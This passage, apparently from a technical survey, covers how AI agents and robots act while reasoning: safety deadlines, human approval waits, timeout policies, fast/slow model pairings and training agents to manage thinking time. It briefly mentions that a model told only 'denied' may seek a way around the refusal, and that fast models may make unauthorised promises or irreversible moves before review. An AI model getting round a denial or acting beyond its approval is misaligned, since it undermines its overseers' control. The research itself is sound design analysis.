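Most people need longer than that. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Average take-over times ranged from 0.87 seconds, when drivers only had to brake for an obvious red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when they had a one-minute countdown. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had practised. Holding a phone or looking at something else slowed them down. According to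 one earlier review cited in the paper, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. According to another, 10 seconds is adequate.

An average is a poor basis for a deadline because many people take longer. Longer averages also came with more variation. In the countdown study, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so some drivers would have needed half a minute. Handing over is a safe default only if the car can keep driving safely for that long and has a fallback if nobody responds. Rules for automated lane-keeping systems require such a fallback, and the car must be able to stop by itself when the driver ignores a request to take over.

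### How long an old plan stays safe

A robot that continues its old plan makes progress, but the plan becomes less reliable as the people around it move. A robot that stops immediately avoids this risk but wastes time. Iqbal proposes that it continue until a *staleness deadline*, the latest moment at which it can still switch safely from the old plan to braking. In the experiments, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, reads a corridor sign or a delivery request while the robot is already moving. The robot's software works out the deadline without waiting for the model:

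1. **Predict where pedestrians could be.** The software draws a disc around each person's predicted position and makes it larger the further ahead it looks. To set the size, Iqbal compared predictions with actual paths in simulated scenes and recorded the worst error in each. If the designer accepts that 5 per cent of scenes may exceed the margin, the discs must be large enough to cover the worst error in about 950 of 1,000 scenes.
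2. **Allow for the robot's own errors.** A real robot doesn't follow its calculated path exactly. The software surrounds that path with a *deviation tube*, whose width Iqbal set in the same way from simulated runs.
3. **Try out different switching times.** For every fifth of a second from 0 to 10 seconds, the software calculates what would happen if the robot followed its plan until then and braked. It keeps the latest time at which the robot would stay clear of walls and pedestrian discs until it stopped.
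4. **Brake at the deadline.** A clock triggers the brakes whether or not the model has answered. If no switching time is safe, the robot brakes at once.

In slightly simplified notation, the deadline is

$$T_{\text{safe}} = \max\{\,s : h(\bar{x}_s(\tau),\tau) - \Delta_s(\tau) \ge 0 \ \text{ whenever the robot is moving}\,\}$$

Here *s* is the switching time and *x̄*ₛ is the path calculated for that switch. The robot's clearance from walls and pedestrian discs at time τ is *h*, and the deviation tube extends a distance Δ on each side of the path.

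Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are 12 metres apart and move toward each other at 1 metre per second each. The robot takes one second and half a metre to brake. If it switches to braking at time *s*, the two are 10.5 − 2*s* metres apart when it stops. The software might require a gap of 0.6 metres for their bodies, 0.2 for the robot's deviation and 0.1 for each second of prediction. The prediction covers *s* + 1 seconds, so the required gap is 0.9 + 0.1*s* metres. The actual gap is large enough up to *s* = 4.57 seconds, so the latest switching time on the list is 4.4 seconds.

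When the model answers, the software marks corridors as open or closed and plans a new route. The robot may still be moving while the software checks that route, so the software schedules the switch for a fixed delay after the answer and estimates the range of positions and speeds the robot could have by then. It then checks the route against the same walls, discs and tube, starting from the extremes of that range. If the check succeeds before the scheduled moment, the robot adopts the new route. If it fails or runs late, the old deadline still applies.

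The method's main strength is that its guarantee holds however slowly the model answers, provided people and robots behave as they did in the calibration data. If each margin is set so that at most 5 per cent of cases exceed it, both margins hold in at least 90 per cent of new cases. Close calls should be much rarer than exceeded margins, because a pedestrian who leaves the predicted disc may walk away from the robot rather than towards it.

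### What 81,000 missions showed

Iqbal tested the method in 81,000 simulated missions in a building with corridors 3 metres wide, four pedestrians and a goal 25 metres away. Iqbal ran 1,500 missions for each combination of task, computer and way of setting the model's reasoning budget. A way of setting the budget passed if the results gave strong evidence that close calls were below 3 per cent, wrong decisions below 5 per cent and late arrivals below 10 per cent. Passing therefore required roughly 53 or fewer wrong decisions in 1,500 missions, although 5 per cent would be 75.

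With full reasoning, wrong decisions fell from 25 to 1 per cent for signs and from 37 to 2 per cent for deliveries. Whether the robot could afford that much reasoning depended on its computer:

| Computer | Time to write 256 tokens | Answering at once | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 7 s | Too many wrong decisions | Passed |
| Onboard, otherwise idle | 26 s | Too many wrong decisions | Passed |
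| Onboard, also processing sensor data | 43 s | Too many wrong decisions | Too many late arrivals |

On the busy onboard computer, a 256-token budget was enough to pass on signs. Deliveries needed more reasoning, and the rules that passed gave nearly every request 640 tokens. A developer who tested only on a desktop would have chosen full reasoning and discovered the late arrivals after installing it on the robot.

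Continuing to move until the deadline also saved time. On the desktop, with 256 tokens for each sign, it cut late arrivals by 64 per cent compared with braking whenever the model was reasoning. This was the largest reduction in the study, probably because seven seconds of reasoning can finish before a deadline of up to ten seconds.

The robot never hit a wall or a pedestrian while it was moving. But pedestrians walked into the stopped robot in 23 per cent of the 63,000 missions in the main round, and in 32 per cent of 600 further missions in which the onboard computer ran the model live. The live computer rejected two to seven times as many new routes, so the robot stopped more often. The safety calculation does not cover the time after the robot has stopped. In the example of the approaching pedestrian, the robot begins to brake at 4.4 seconds and stands still at 5.4, and the pedestrian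 reaches it about a second later.

The simulated pedestrians never step aside, so these figures probably overstate how often people would bump into a real robot. On the other hand, the simulated robot receives every pedestrian's position and speed directly, while a real one would have to rely on its sensors. Moving to the side of the corridor before stopping might be a better fallback. The same calculation could set the deadline for this, which would be earlier because the manoeuvre takes longer than braking.

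### Waiting for a person's permission

An agent that asks for approval has usually finished reasoning, but the information behind its action keeps getting older until someone answers. The best evidence on how long people take to answer comes from programmers. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) published about 4,300 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, collected from 43 developers over about eight months. The project's website has since added more sessions.

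- When Claude Code asked a developer to approve a plan, the wait averaged about 21 minutes. SyFI TraceLab, the project's website, counts 239 hours over 672 requests.
- Half of developers' next messages arrived within 86 seconds, but one in ten took more than about 15 minutes and one in a hundred more than 11 hours, according to SyFI TraceLab. This covers all messages, including new tasks.
- For Codex's individual tool calls, all the time outside the tool's own work came to a median of 0.16 seconds and exceeded 10.2 seconds in only one call in a hundred. SyFI TraceLab treats this as an upper limit on approval time, because it also includes delays such as starting the tool.

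The average of 21 minutes is a poor guide to any single request, because most tool calls probably never waited for a person, while a few plans waited for hours. These developers were using the agents for their own work, and a manager who approves payments between meetings may be slower to respond.

Waits can grow sharply when many agents ask people for help at once. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the late answers added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power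 outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some blocked other driverless taxis. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote helpers treat each car separately.

If a team can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A team that copes easily on a normal day can therefore fail in an emergency, when all the cars meet the same problem. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. During the outage, it also instructed them to pull over and park, which is a better default than waiting in the lane.

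### When nobody answers

A *timeout* is a limit on how long an agent waits for a person's answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a study of the software that runs agents, compares three policies: refusing the action when time runs out, waiting indefinitely, and waiting indefinitely but sending one reminder. Refusing the action makes the decision for the person, but waiting can stall the task. Of five programs whose policy Joshi observed, four waited without limit. Joshi's own program also never answers for the person, unless nobody was present when the task started, as with a scheduled job at night. In that case, it is designed to refuse the request immediately.

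Proposals for controlling agents in companies mostly favour refusal. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a security specification, makes refusal the default when a postponed action times out and forbids letting it go ahead. *Right to History* (2026) treats a timeout as a rejection, while *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose between ending the action and keeping it on hold. By contrast, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lets medium-risk actions go ahead unless the user cancels them within a short period, such as 30 seconds. This protects only users who are watching the screen. More than half of the developers' messages in the TraceLab data took longer than 30 seconds.

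Like quitting a task, refusal is sensible only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. Otherwise, the timeout should trigger an interim action:

| Request | If nobody answers | What the timeout should do |
|---|---|---|
| Make a large payment | The payment is late | Refuse, and ask again later |
| Permanently block a bank account after suspected fraud | More money may disappear | Freeze the account briefly and keep asking |
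| Close the valve on a burst pipe | The flat floods | Close the valve and tell the owner |
| Drive across a junction with dark traffic lights | The car blocks the lane | Pull over and wait there |

If actions go ahead when an approval request times out, an attacker could trigger a request when nobody is likely to answer. The interim action should be narrow and easy to reverse, and a person should have authorised it in advance. The bank's agent may then freeze an account for an hour, but it still needs an answer before blocking the account permanently.

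The length of the timeout should follow from the harm, in the same way as a staleness deadline. If the harm becomes unacceptable after *D* seconds and the interim action takes *B* seconds, the agent can wait at most

$$T_{\text{timeout}} = D - B$$

For example, if a tank will overflow in 12 minutes and closing its inlet takes 2 minutes, the agent can wait at most 10 minutes before it starts closing the inlet. If its operators reply as quickly as the developers did, more than one answer in ten will come too late. If closing the inlet does little harm, the agent should close it first and then ask what to do next.

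In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent can do other tasks while a request is pending. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* also lets independent actions proceed, but limits how many postponed actions can build up. If a request times out, Joshi recommends telling the agent that nobody was available and that the action didn't happen, because a model that reads only "denied" may look for a way around the refusal.

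A late approval can be as dangerous as no approval, since the person may be agreeing to something that no longer makes sense. *Agent-First Tool API* saves the request and later resumes it with exactly the same details. This stops the agent from substituting a different action, but circumstances can still change during the wait. *Right to History* checks permissions again after approval in case they have changed. In *Faramesh* (2026), approval only updates the system's records, and the software then evaluates the action again before allowing it. Such checks can still miss a change in the facts that the person relied on, unless the request includes those facts. For example, approval for a $500 ticket should include a price limit, so that the software refuses to buy it at $700 an hour later.

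## Running a fast and a slow reasoner together

A default action stays the same whatever happens while the agent thinks, so a drone that hovers by default keeps hovering even as a crane swings towards it. A *reflex policy* is a fast rule or small model that can act at every moment without long reasoning. It could move the drone out of the way, but it may do badly at problems that need several steps of foresight. Some agents therefore run a fast process that acts on the latest observation alongside a slow one that plans. The fast process in these designs chooses most or all of the actions, unlike the small model in NightWatch, which watches the screen but never chooses an action.

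### Three games and a token clock

Wen and colleagues built the *Real-Time Reasoning Gym* to test such designs. It consists of three games that keep running while the agent reasons:

- In *Freeway*, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic, and a collision sends it back to the start.
- In *Snake*, the agent steers a growing snake towards apples that disappear after a while. The game ends if the snake hits an obstacle or itself.
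- In *Overcooked*, the agent makes soup with a partner that follows its own script.

The clock again counts tokens, and each game step lasts from 32,000 tokens (low time pressure) down to 4,000 (high). If the agent has no action ready, the player in Freeway or Snake keeps moving in the same direction, and the cook stands idle.

The researchers' own design, AgileThinker, runs two language models side by side. If a step lasts 8,000 tokens and the fast model gets the last 2,000, the step goes like this:

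1. The slow model, DeepSeek-R1, reasons for 6,000 tokens about a plan of several moves. It works from the state of the game when it began, which may be several steps old.
2. The fast model, DeepSeek-V3, receives the current state and everything the slow model has written so far, even if that breaks off in the middle of a thought. Its prompt warns that the text may no longer match the situation.
3. The fast model chooses one action within its 2,000 tokens, while the slow model keeps reasoning.
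4. The game advances, and the slow model carries the same reasoning into the next step.

Earlier pairings either kept the two models separate or made one wait for the other to finish. Here, a warning from the slow model can affect the next move long before its plan is complete.

### What the slow model's notes add

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also ran each model alone. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three games at medium difficulty.

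| Tokens per game step | Slow model alone | Fast model alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The fast model has a different weakness, which is that it does poorly in hard games, where routes are longer or there are more obstacles. With 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

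One game of Snake shows how the slow model's notes help the fast model. The fast model alone went for the nearest apple and crashed three moves later. The slow model alone identified the trap, but it was still analysing the game as it had been two steps earlier, so the snake kept moving left by default. In AgileThinker, the fast model read the unfinished analysis and turned the snake upwards, towards a safer apple.

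Combining the two models helps only when the task is too hard for the fast model and the time is too short for the slow one. In easy games, the fast model alone did as well as AgileThinker, which runs both. With a budget of 32,000 tokens per step, the slow model alone scored slightly higher than AgileThinker, mainly because of Snake, where it scored 0.96 and AgileThinker scored 0.83. If the fast model can depart from a good plan, it sometimes makes the plan worse.

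Running two models also takes more computation, but the extra computation explains little of the gain. When the two models took turns and shared one model's token budget, AgileThinker's average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72.

Wen and colleagues used a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for both roles, with reasoning switched on for the slow one and off for the fast one. Under the heaviest pressure, in hard games with 4,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker averaged 0.39, slightly below the fast model's 0.42 on its own. Perhaps the slow model's notes were so incomplete that they only distracted the fast one. At 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker was ahead again.

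### Dividing the time

The designer has to decide how much of each step the fast model gets. With only 500 of 8,000 tokens, it can't work out what the plan means for the current state. If its share is too large, it has to start early, so it sees less of the slow model's reasoning and then sits idle. The best share was close to the most the fast model writes without a limit, which was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games. AgileThinker beat each model running alone over a wide range of shares, so a rough estimate is enough. Schneider and colleagues object to fixing the ratio in advance, and the agents they trained against a clock outscored AgileThinker.

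A simpler idea is to let the slow model reason alone and cut it off when time runs out. Wen and colleagues tried this with a cap of 4,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.01. It usually hadn't chosen an action when it reached the cap, so the default action was used instead. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash has a built-in setting to limit its reasoning, but it often exceeded the limit.

AgileThinker works more like an anytime algorithm, because the fast model can turn unfinished reasoning into an action at any point.

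The researchers also checked the token clock against real time. On DeepSeek's own service, running time rose almost exactly in line with the number of tokens, at about 0.047 seconds each. They then replayed the games with a fixed six minutes per step, which is roughly 8,000 tokens:

| Game | Slow model alone | Fast model alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
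| Overcooked | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

This confirms that counting tokens is a fair way to simulate time. But the cars moved only once every six minutes, far less often than in real traffic. With one-second steps, the same models would have to generate tokens nearly 400 times as fast or use far fewer of them.

### Acting first and correcting later

Zheng reverses the order, so the agent acts before the slow model contributes anything. The tests use HAZARD, a set of simulated fires, floods and storms in which an agent must rescue objects worth either 5 points or 1 point. A damaged object earns half its points, and a destroyed one earns none.

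A fire lasts at most 1,500 frames, at 30 frames per second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 13 seconds per decision, so the agent stood still for 392 frames each time, more than a quarter of the fire. The share of value it rescued fell from 0.77 when the simulator paused for each decision to 0.10 when the simulator kept running. A simple rule that decides instantly rescued 0.33 with the pauses and 0.35 without them.

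In Zheng's design, a reflex policy picks a target and the agent sets off at once. The slow model, a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training, receives the current action and the newest observations, checks whether the action still makes sense and, if not, suggests a better one. In one example, the agent sees a bag worth 5 and a hairbrush worth 1, and the slow model rejects the current action and chooses the bag. Zheng tested two reflex policies, the simple rule and a plan that a language model prepares in advance.

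| Agent | Delay before acting | Actions per scene | Share of value rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0 s | 26 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 2.5 s | 11 | 0.25 |
| Simple rule, corrected by the slow model | 0 s | 27 | 0.37 |
| Prepared plan | 0.4 s | 20 | 0.40 |
| Prepared plan, corrected by the slow model | 0.4 s | 25 | 0.44 |

The gain from better timing is smaller than it looks in the table. The extra training alone raised GPT-3.5 from 0.25 to 0.35, so the corrected rule only barely outperforms a trained model that stops to think. The prepared plan outperforms that model more clearly.

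Both designs keep the slow model busy most of the time. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), a study of the shooting game Doom, instead uses it only when something seems wrong. A fast model issues a command every half-second. If its confidence is low or it makes no progress, a slower model analyzes the screen and sets a plan while the game continues. In the main versions, the typical plan took effect 9 to 29 seconds after the screen image it was based on.

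No version reached the exit. Bailo also tested a fixed rule that made the agent explore whenever it got stuck. The agent covered as much ground with this rule as with the slow model's plans, but it died 2.7 times per game instead of 1.3. With three games per version, that difference could be luck. Any such system is still worth comparing with a fixed rule, because part of the slow model's benefit may come from breaking the agent's bad habit rather than from the quality of the thinking.

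### Deliberating in advance

An agent can also do its slow reasoning before it needs the answer. Zheng's prepared plan is a list of objects in the order the agent should rescue them. The agent works through it without consulting the model again until the scene has changed too much. To judge this, the software adds up weighted scores for the time that has passed, the agent's own movement, changes to objects and the spread of the hazard, and it asks for a new plan when the sum reaches 0.6. The score for objects is

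$$S_O = \frac{\sum_{o\ \text{changed}} w(o)}{\sum_{o} w(o)}, \qquad w(o) = 1 + \beta\, v(o)$$

where *v* is the higher of an object's values then and now, and β sets how much value matters. Suppose β is 1 and a room contains a bag worth 5 and two objects worth 1 each, which gives weights of 6, 2 and 2. If a flood carries off the bag, the score is 0.6. If it carries off one of the small objects, the score is only 0.2, and the agent may keep the old plan even if that object is next on its list. The formula measures how much the scene has changed, whereas a validity check would test whether the next step still makes sense.

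Robots can cache their reasoning in a similar way. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a robot whose reasoning is hundreds of tokens long but changes little from one moment to the next. The robot reuses its most recent reasoning, so it can produce each movement in about seven tokens while it updates the reasoning in the background.

A plan can also contain branches for different situations. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), a language model picks out the guesses in its reasoning, such as "The apple might be in the kitchen", and arranges them in a tree of true-or-false questions. Each path ends in an action that is ready to use. The tree is limited to three levels, and so to eight actions, while a full tree for ten uncertain facts would need 1,024 actions.

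The branches have to share the same steps until the agent can tell which situation it is in. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks at a switch and then walks to whichever door is open. As with the agent that prepared for on-screen prompts, preparation helps less when events are hard to foresee. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) has a chatbot reason about a user's likely answers before they arrive. This saved the most time in a guessing game and less with simulated patients, whose answers vary more.

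A prepared branch is useless if the agent can no longer reach it. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for delivery drones. A small model compares the current scene with ordinary past ones 20 times a second. If it finds something unusual, such as burning debris on the landing pad, it calls a large model to decide whether to continue or land elsewhere. Until the answer arrives, the drone follows only paths from which it can still reach every prepared landing site, even if it has to slow down. This guarantee holds only if the large model responds within a time limit, so a slow network connection could break it.

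The slow model can also write a program that chooses every action without further reasoning. Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 do this in the Gym. With 32,000 tokens per step, the programs scored 0.94 in Freeway, where a program can search all possible routes. They scored 0.21 in Snake, where the published example looked only five moves ahead, and 0.58 in Overcooked. One Overcooked program had the cook stand idle with an onion when all pots were full, instead of putting it down and serving the soup that was ready. Successive programs also had different priorities, so the cook switched back and forth between tasks.

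A program based on a past success can be more reliable. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's successful run on a computer into a program for repeating the task. The program checks the screen before each step and returns control to the full agent if something looks wrong. It runs 8.5 to 13 times as fast as the agent because it makes no model calls.

Such a check can miss errors it doesn't test for. In Li's program for adding a phone contact, the check after typing the first name looks only for the last-name field, so it would pass even if the first name were missing. Li found that some programs ran to the last step without completing the task. The system therefore runs each new program from a clean start and keeps it only if a separate evaluator confirms the result. Without this test, performance worsened over repeated runs as faulty programs accumulated.

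When a check fails during a task, the agent must return to slow reasoning with less time than it had at the start. A prepared plan therefore still needs to include a safe action the agent can take while it reasons.

### When the fast model acts too soon

In AgileThinker, the fast model chooses the action even if the slow model reaches a different conclusion. In Zheng's agent, the slow model flags a problem only after the action has begun. Neither matters much if the agent is walking towards an object, because it can turn back, but a payment may be final before the slow model has got far in its reasoning. Spoken replies can also be hard to undo. The voice agent in Li and Shi's *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) begins a fast reply while slower reasoning continues, which cuts the wait for a first response by about two thirds. If the fast reply promises a refund that the customer isn't entitled to,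 the agent can correct itself only after the customer has heard the promise.

One remedy is to limit the fast model to actions the agent can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an agent can always delete a mistake from its record of the task, but can only partly reverse the mistake's effects on the world. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) therefore lets a fast model act ahead of the slow one only by taking actions on a fixed list, such as looking something up.

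*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of such a restriction. In its setup, a small model looks up information freely but pauses before the first action that would change anything, such as modifying an order. A much larger model then reads the steps so far and either approves them or replaces the first bad one.

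| Tasks | Success: small alone | Success: large alone | Success: small with review | Time: small alone | Time: large alone | Time: small with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 70 s | 305 s | 126 s |
| Shop service | 80.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 46 s | 162 s | 88 s |
| Food delivery | 34.0% | 48.0% | 44.5% | 86 s | 197 s | 135 s |
| Business workflows | 6.8% | 15.2% | 10.5% | 60 s | 307 s | 175 s |

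With review, tasks took 1.6 to 2.9 times as long as with the small model alone, but they were still much faster than with the large model alone. In food delivery, the large model rejected something in about 77 per cent of its reviews. Many of the rejected steps were probably unhelpful rather than dangerous, but without review the small model would have taken them all.

The usual setting doesn't hold messages to the customer for review, so the fast model can still make a promise that the large one would have refused. Reviewing these messages too made the shop tasks take 2.5 to 3 times as long again, which was slower than using the large model for everything.

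Checking only the irreversible steps can add little delay when such steps are rare. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* on simulated repairs at a Moon base. Their robot acts on its planner's assumptions when it can undo the step, but measures or asks before doing anything irreversible. In one repair, it needs a power module from a unit that is still live, and pulling the module out would permanently damage the connector. The robot asks Earth for permission and, during the wait of about five minutes, removes the broken module from the other unit.

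In 21,000 trials with accurate sensors, the robot never took a hazardous step. A robot that acted on every assumption did so in 7 per cent of them. The typical run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a robot that checked before every action. To be this safe, the robot needs a correct list of irreversible actions and of the conditions that make each one safe. The repair may also not happen, because the robot has to stop if Earth refuses or sets below the horizon before it can answer.

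The loss model gives a rough rule for when to hold a step. If the fast model's choice is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong step costs *W*, and a review takes *R* seconds and catches every mistake, holding is worthwhile when

$$p\,W > c\,R$$

With *W* = 1,000 and a ten-second review, the agent should hold the step if *p* is above 1 per cent when *c*, the loss per second of delay, is 1, and above 10 per cent when *c* is 10. Doing useful work during the review, as the robot does, lowers *c*, so the agent should hold at lower values of *p*.

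Some fast processes can't wait for approval before every irreversible step. In the game Snake, no move can be undone, and if the fast model waits, the default action moves the snake anyway. A car can't undo an emergency stop that causes a rear-end collision, but it may have no time to wait for approval to brake. The designer has to decide in advance which irreversible steps the fast process may take by itself, and test it especially thoroughly on those steps.

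## Training agents to choose how long to think

In most designs that pair a fast reasoner with a slow one, a person decides in advance how to divide the time between them. An agent can also learn this division from experience. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives rewards for good outcomes, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to them. If the world keeps running while the agent thinks during training, the agent can learn how much reward it loses by delaying.

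### From a fixed delay to a chosen one

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, assumes that the world waits while the agent picks an action. This suits chess, but not driving. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the pause with a delay of exactly one time step. While the agent chooses its next action, the world moves on under the previous one. The agent therefore has to consider both the state of the world, *s*, and the action already under way, *a*. The two change together:

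$$\kappa(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here *p* describes how the world changes under the current action, and π is the agent's choice of the next action. A driver approaching a bend needs to know both where the car is and whether the wheels are already turned.

An ordinary algorithm can learn in a world that keeps moving while the agent chooses an action, if the current action is added to the state. But when Ramstedt and Pal tried this on simulated robots, Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm, did worse than when the world paused for each choice. They suggest this was because it had to learn from data that a new action has no effect for one step. Their own algorithm, which has this delay built in, learned faster and earned more reward. In a driving simulator, it even outperformed Soft Actor-Critic with the pauses. A short delay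 seems to do much less harm if the training method accounts for it.

A fixed delay gives an easy decision as much time as a hard one. Muppidi and colleagues let the agent choose the delay for each decision.

### A small network that sets the search time

Their agent plays video games with a planner modelled on AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that taught itself chess and Go. The planner combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves, with a search through possible continuations. More search gives better moves but takes longer. A second, much smaller network, the *gate*, looks at the game and decides how many frames the search may take, from one to four. If it picks four, the following happens:

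1. The planner starts searching.
2. For three frames, a reflex policy makes the moves. This is the planner's own network without any search, which takes about 2 milliseconds per move.
3. In the fourth frame, the agent plays the move that the search has found, and the gate chooses again.

The search simulates the reflex moves the agent is about to make, so it looks for the best move in the position where that move will take effect. The planner runs 32 simulations per frame whatever the gate picks, so waiting gives the agent no extra computation overall but lets it use more on a single decision.

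The gate learns from the game score alone. If it picks *k* frames in state *s*, the value it expects is

$$V(s_t) = E\left[\,\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{j}\, r_{t+j} + \gamma^{k}\, V(s_{t+k})\right]$$

where *r* is the reward in each frame and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula contains no penalty for thinking. If a ghost catches Pac-Man during a four-frame search, the agent simply loses the points it would have gone on to earn. The gate thus learns an estimate of the value of computation from what happens in the game, and nobody has to set a cost per second.

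Muppidi and colleagues tested this in three games that keep moving (Pac-Man, Snake and a real-time version of Tetris) and in two board games with clocks, Speed Hex and Speed Go. In the board games, the position stays the same while a player thinks, but each player's total thinking time is limited. A player who runs out must use the reflex policy for the rest of the game. The board game scores are results against other strategies, where 0.5 is an even match.

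| Game | Best fixed search time | Best hand-written rule | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | – | 2,370 |
| Real-time Tetris | 27.6 | – | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.9 | – | 16.5 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The gate came first in all five games, but its lead is less certain in some. In a separate test, the unmodified Pac-Man and Snake gates scored 2,246 and 15.2, which would reduce the lead from about 10 per cent to 5 in Pac-Man and from 11 to 2 in Snake. The Tetris gate scored 44.0 in that test, still far above the best score with a fixed search time. An agent that picked its search time at random did worse than one with any fixed time, so varying the time helps only if the agent thinks longer at the right moments.

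The researchers also ran the three moving games in real time, with the game on one graphics card and the planner on another. Without further training, the agents scored about as well at nine frames per second as they had in simulation. But at 12 frames per second, the slowest card missed half its deadlines in Tetris.

### Danger can call for less thought

The Pac-Man agent usually acted after one frame when a ghost was close, tended to take two at medium distances, and used the full four when the nearest ghost was far away. The Tetris agent, by contrast, acted at once when the board was almost empty and searched for two or four frames when the stack reached about 12 of the board's 20 rows. The Snake agent also searched longer when it had few safe squares left. Immediately after eating, when its body had just grown, it chose three frames 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 3.2 per cent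 overall.

Muppidi and colleagues summarize this in one caption by saying that agents plan more deeply in dangerous or constrained positions, but their Pac-Man results don't fit that description. The loss model offers an explanation. Danger can raise the loss from a wrong decision, *W*, or the loss from delay, *c*, and the best thinking time depends on their ratio. A tall stack in Tetris makes a badly placed piece much more harmful, but the pieces fall no faster. In Pac-Man, a nearby ghost makes every frame of delay more dangerous.

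The link between ghosts and search time is only a correlation, though. The score didn't fall when the researchers blanked out the gate's direct view of the Pac-Man board, but the gate could still have detected ghosts through the planner's internal summary of the position. When they instead blanked out how far the game had progressed, the score fell from 2,246 to 1,571. The gate also became quicker to act late in the game, so it may have learned to base search time partly on the stage of the game.

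### Teaching a language model to reason against a clock

Researchers also train language models to vary how much they reason. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) trains an agent to reason before some actions but not others. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) lets the agent choose among four depths of thought at each step. These methods can save a lot of computation. But in *When Should Agents Think?*, a new observation arrives only after the agent acts, so the agent never encounters a change that happens while it reasons.

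Schneider and colleagues trained a model in games that keep running, a method they call *real-time reasoning training*. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and had it play several attempts at each game. Training then made the reasoning and moves from the better attempts more likely. The method has three parts:

- **Data from a running world.** The agent sees what happens when it takes too long to choose a move.
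- **Observations during reasoning.** After each update, the software inserts the new state of the game into the agent's unfinished reasoning. In one example, the agent learns in the middle of a thought that a car is approaching and changes its plan. With the usual method, it would see the car only after its next move.
- **Rising time pressure.** Training starts with 1,600 tokens between updates, which is close to a paused world. Every 40 training steps, the interval shrinks by the same proportion until it reaches its target. For a target of 50 tokens, it shrinks by about 20 per cent each time.

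In the basic version of Frogger, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far side and 0 if a car hits it. In Snake, it gets 0.2 for each of five pieces of food. As in the gate's training, the agent receives no separate penalty for long reasoning.

Schneider and colleagues added the parts one at a time in Snake. The figures are the agent's share of the maximum reward, both in new games of the kinds used in training and in one kind it had never played. The column headings give the number of tokens between updates.

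| Training | Familiar, 200 | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 50 | New, 200 | New, 100 | New, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused world | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + running world | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + rising time pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Training in a running world made the largest difference, about 48 percentage points on average. New observations helped most at 200 tokens per update, while rising time pressure helped most in the faster familiar games. In the new game at the fastest speed, rising pressure added only 3 points, so the agent's skill at working quickly carried over less well to an unfamiliar task. Because rising pressure was the last step added, the table doesn't show how much it would help an agent that gets no observations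 while it reasons.

### Who fails by acting and who by waiting

The totals don't show how each agent fails, so Schneider and colleagues sorted the losses in a harder version of Frogger that none of the agents had trained on. The frog has to cross the road and return to its starting square. One agent in the comparison has a reasoning budget equal to the interval between updates, so it always has a move ready. Each figure is a percentage of about 2,000 games.

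| Tokens per update | Agent | Failure by inaction | Failure by action | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
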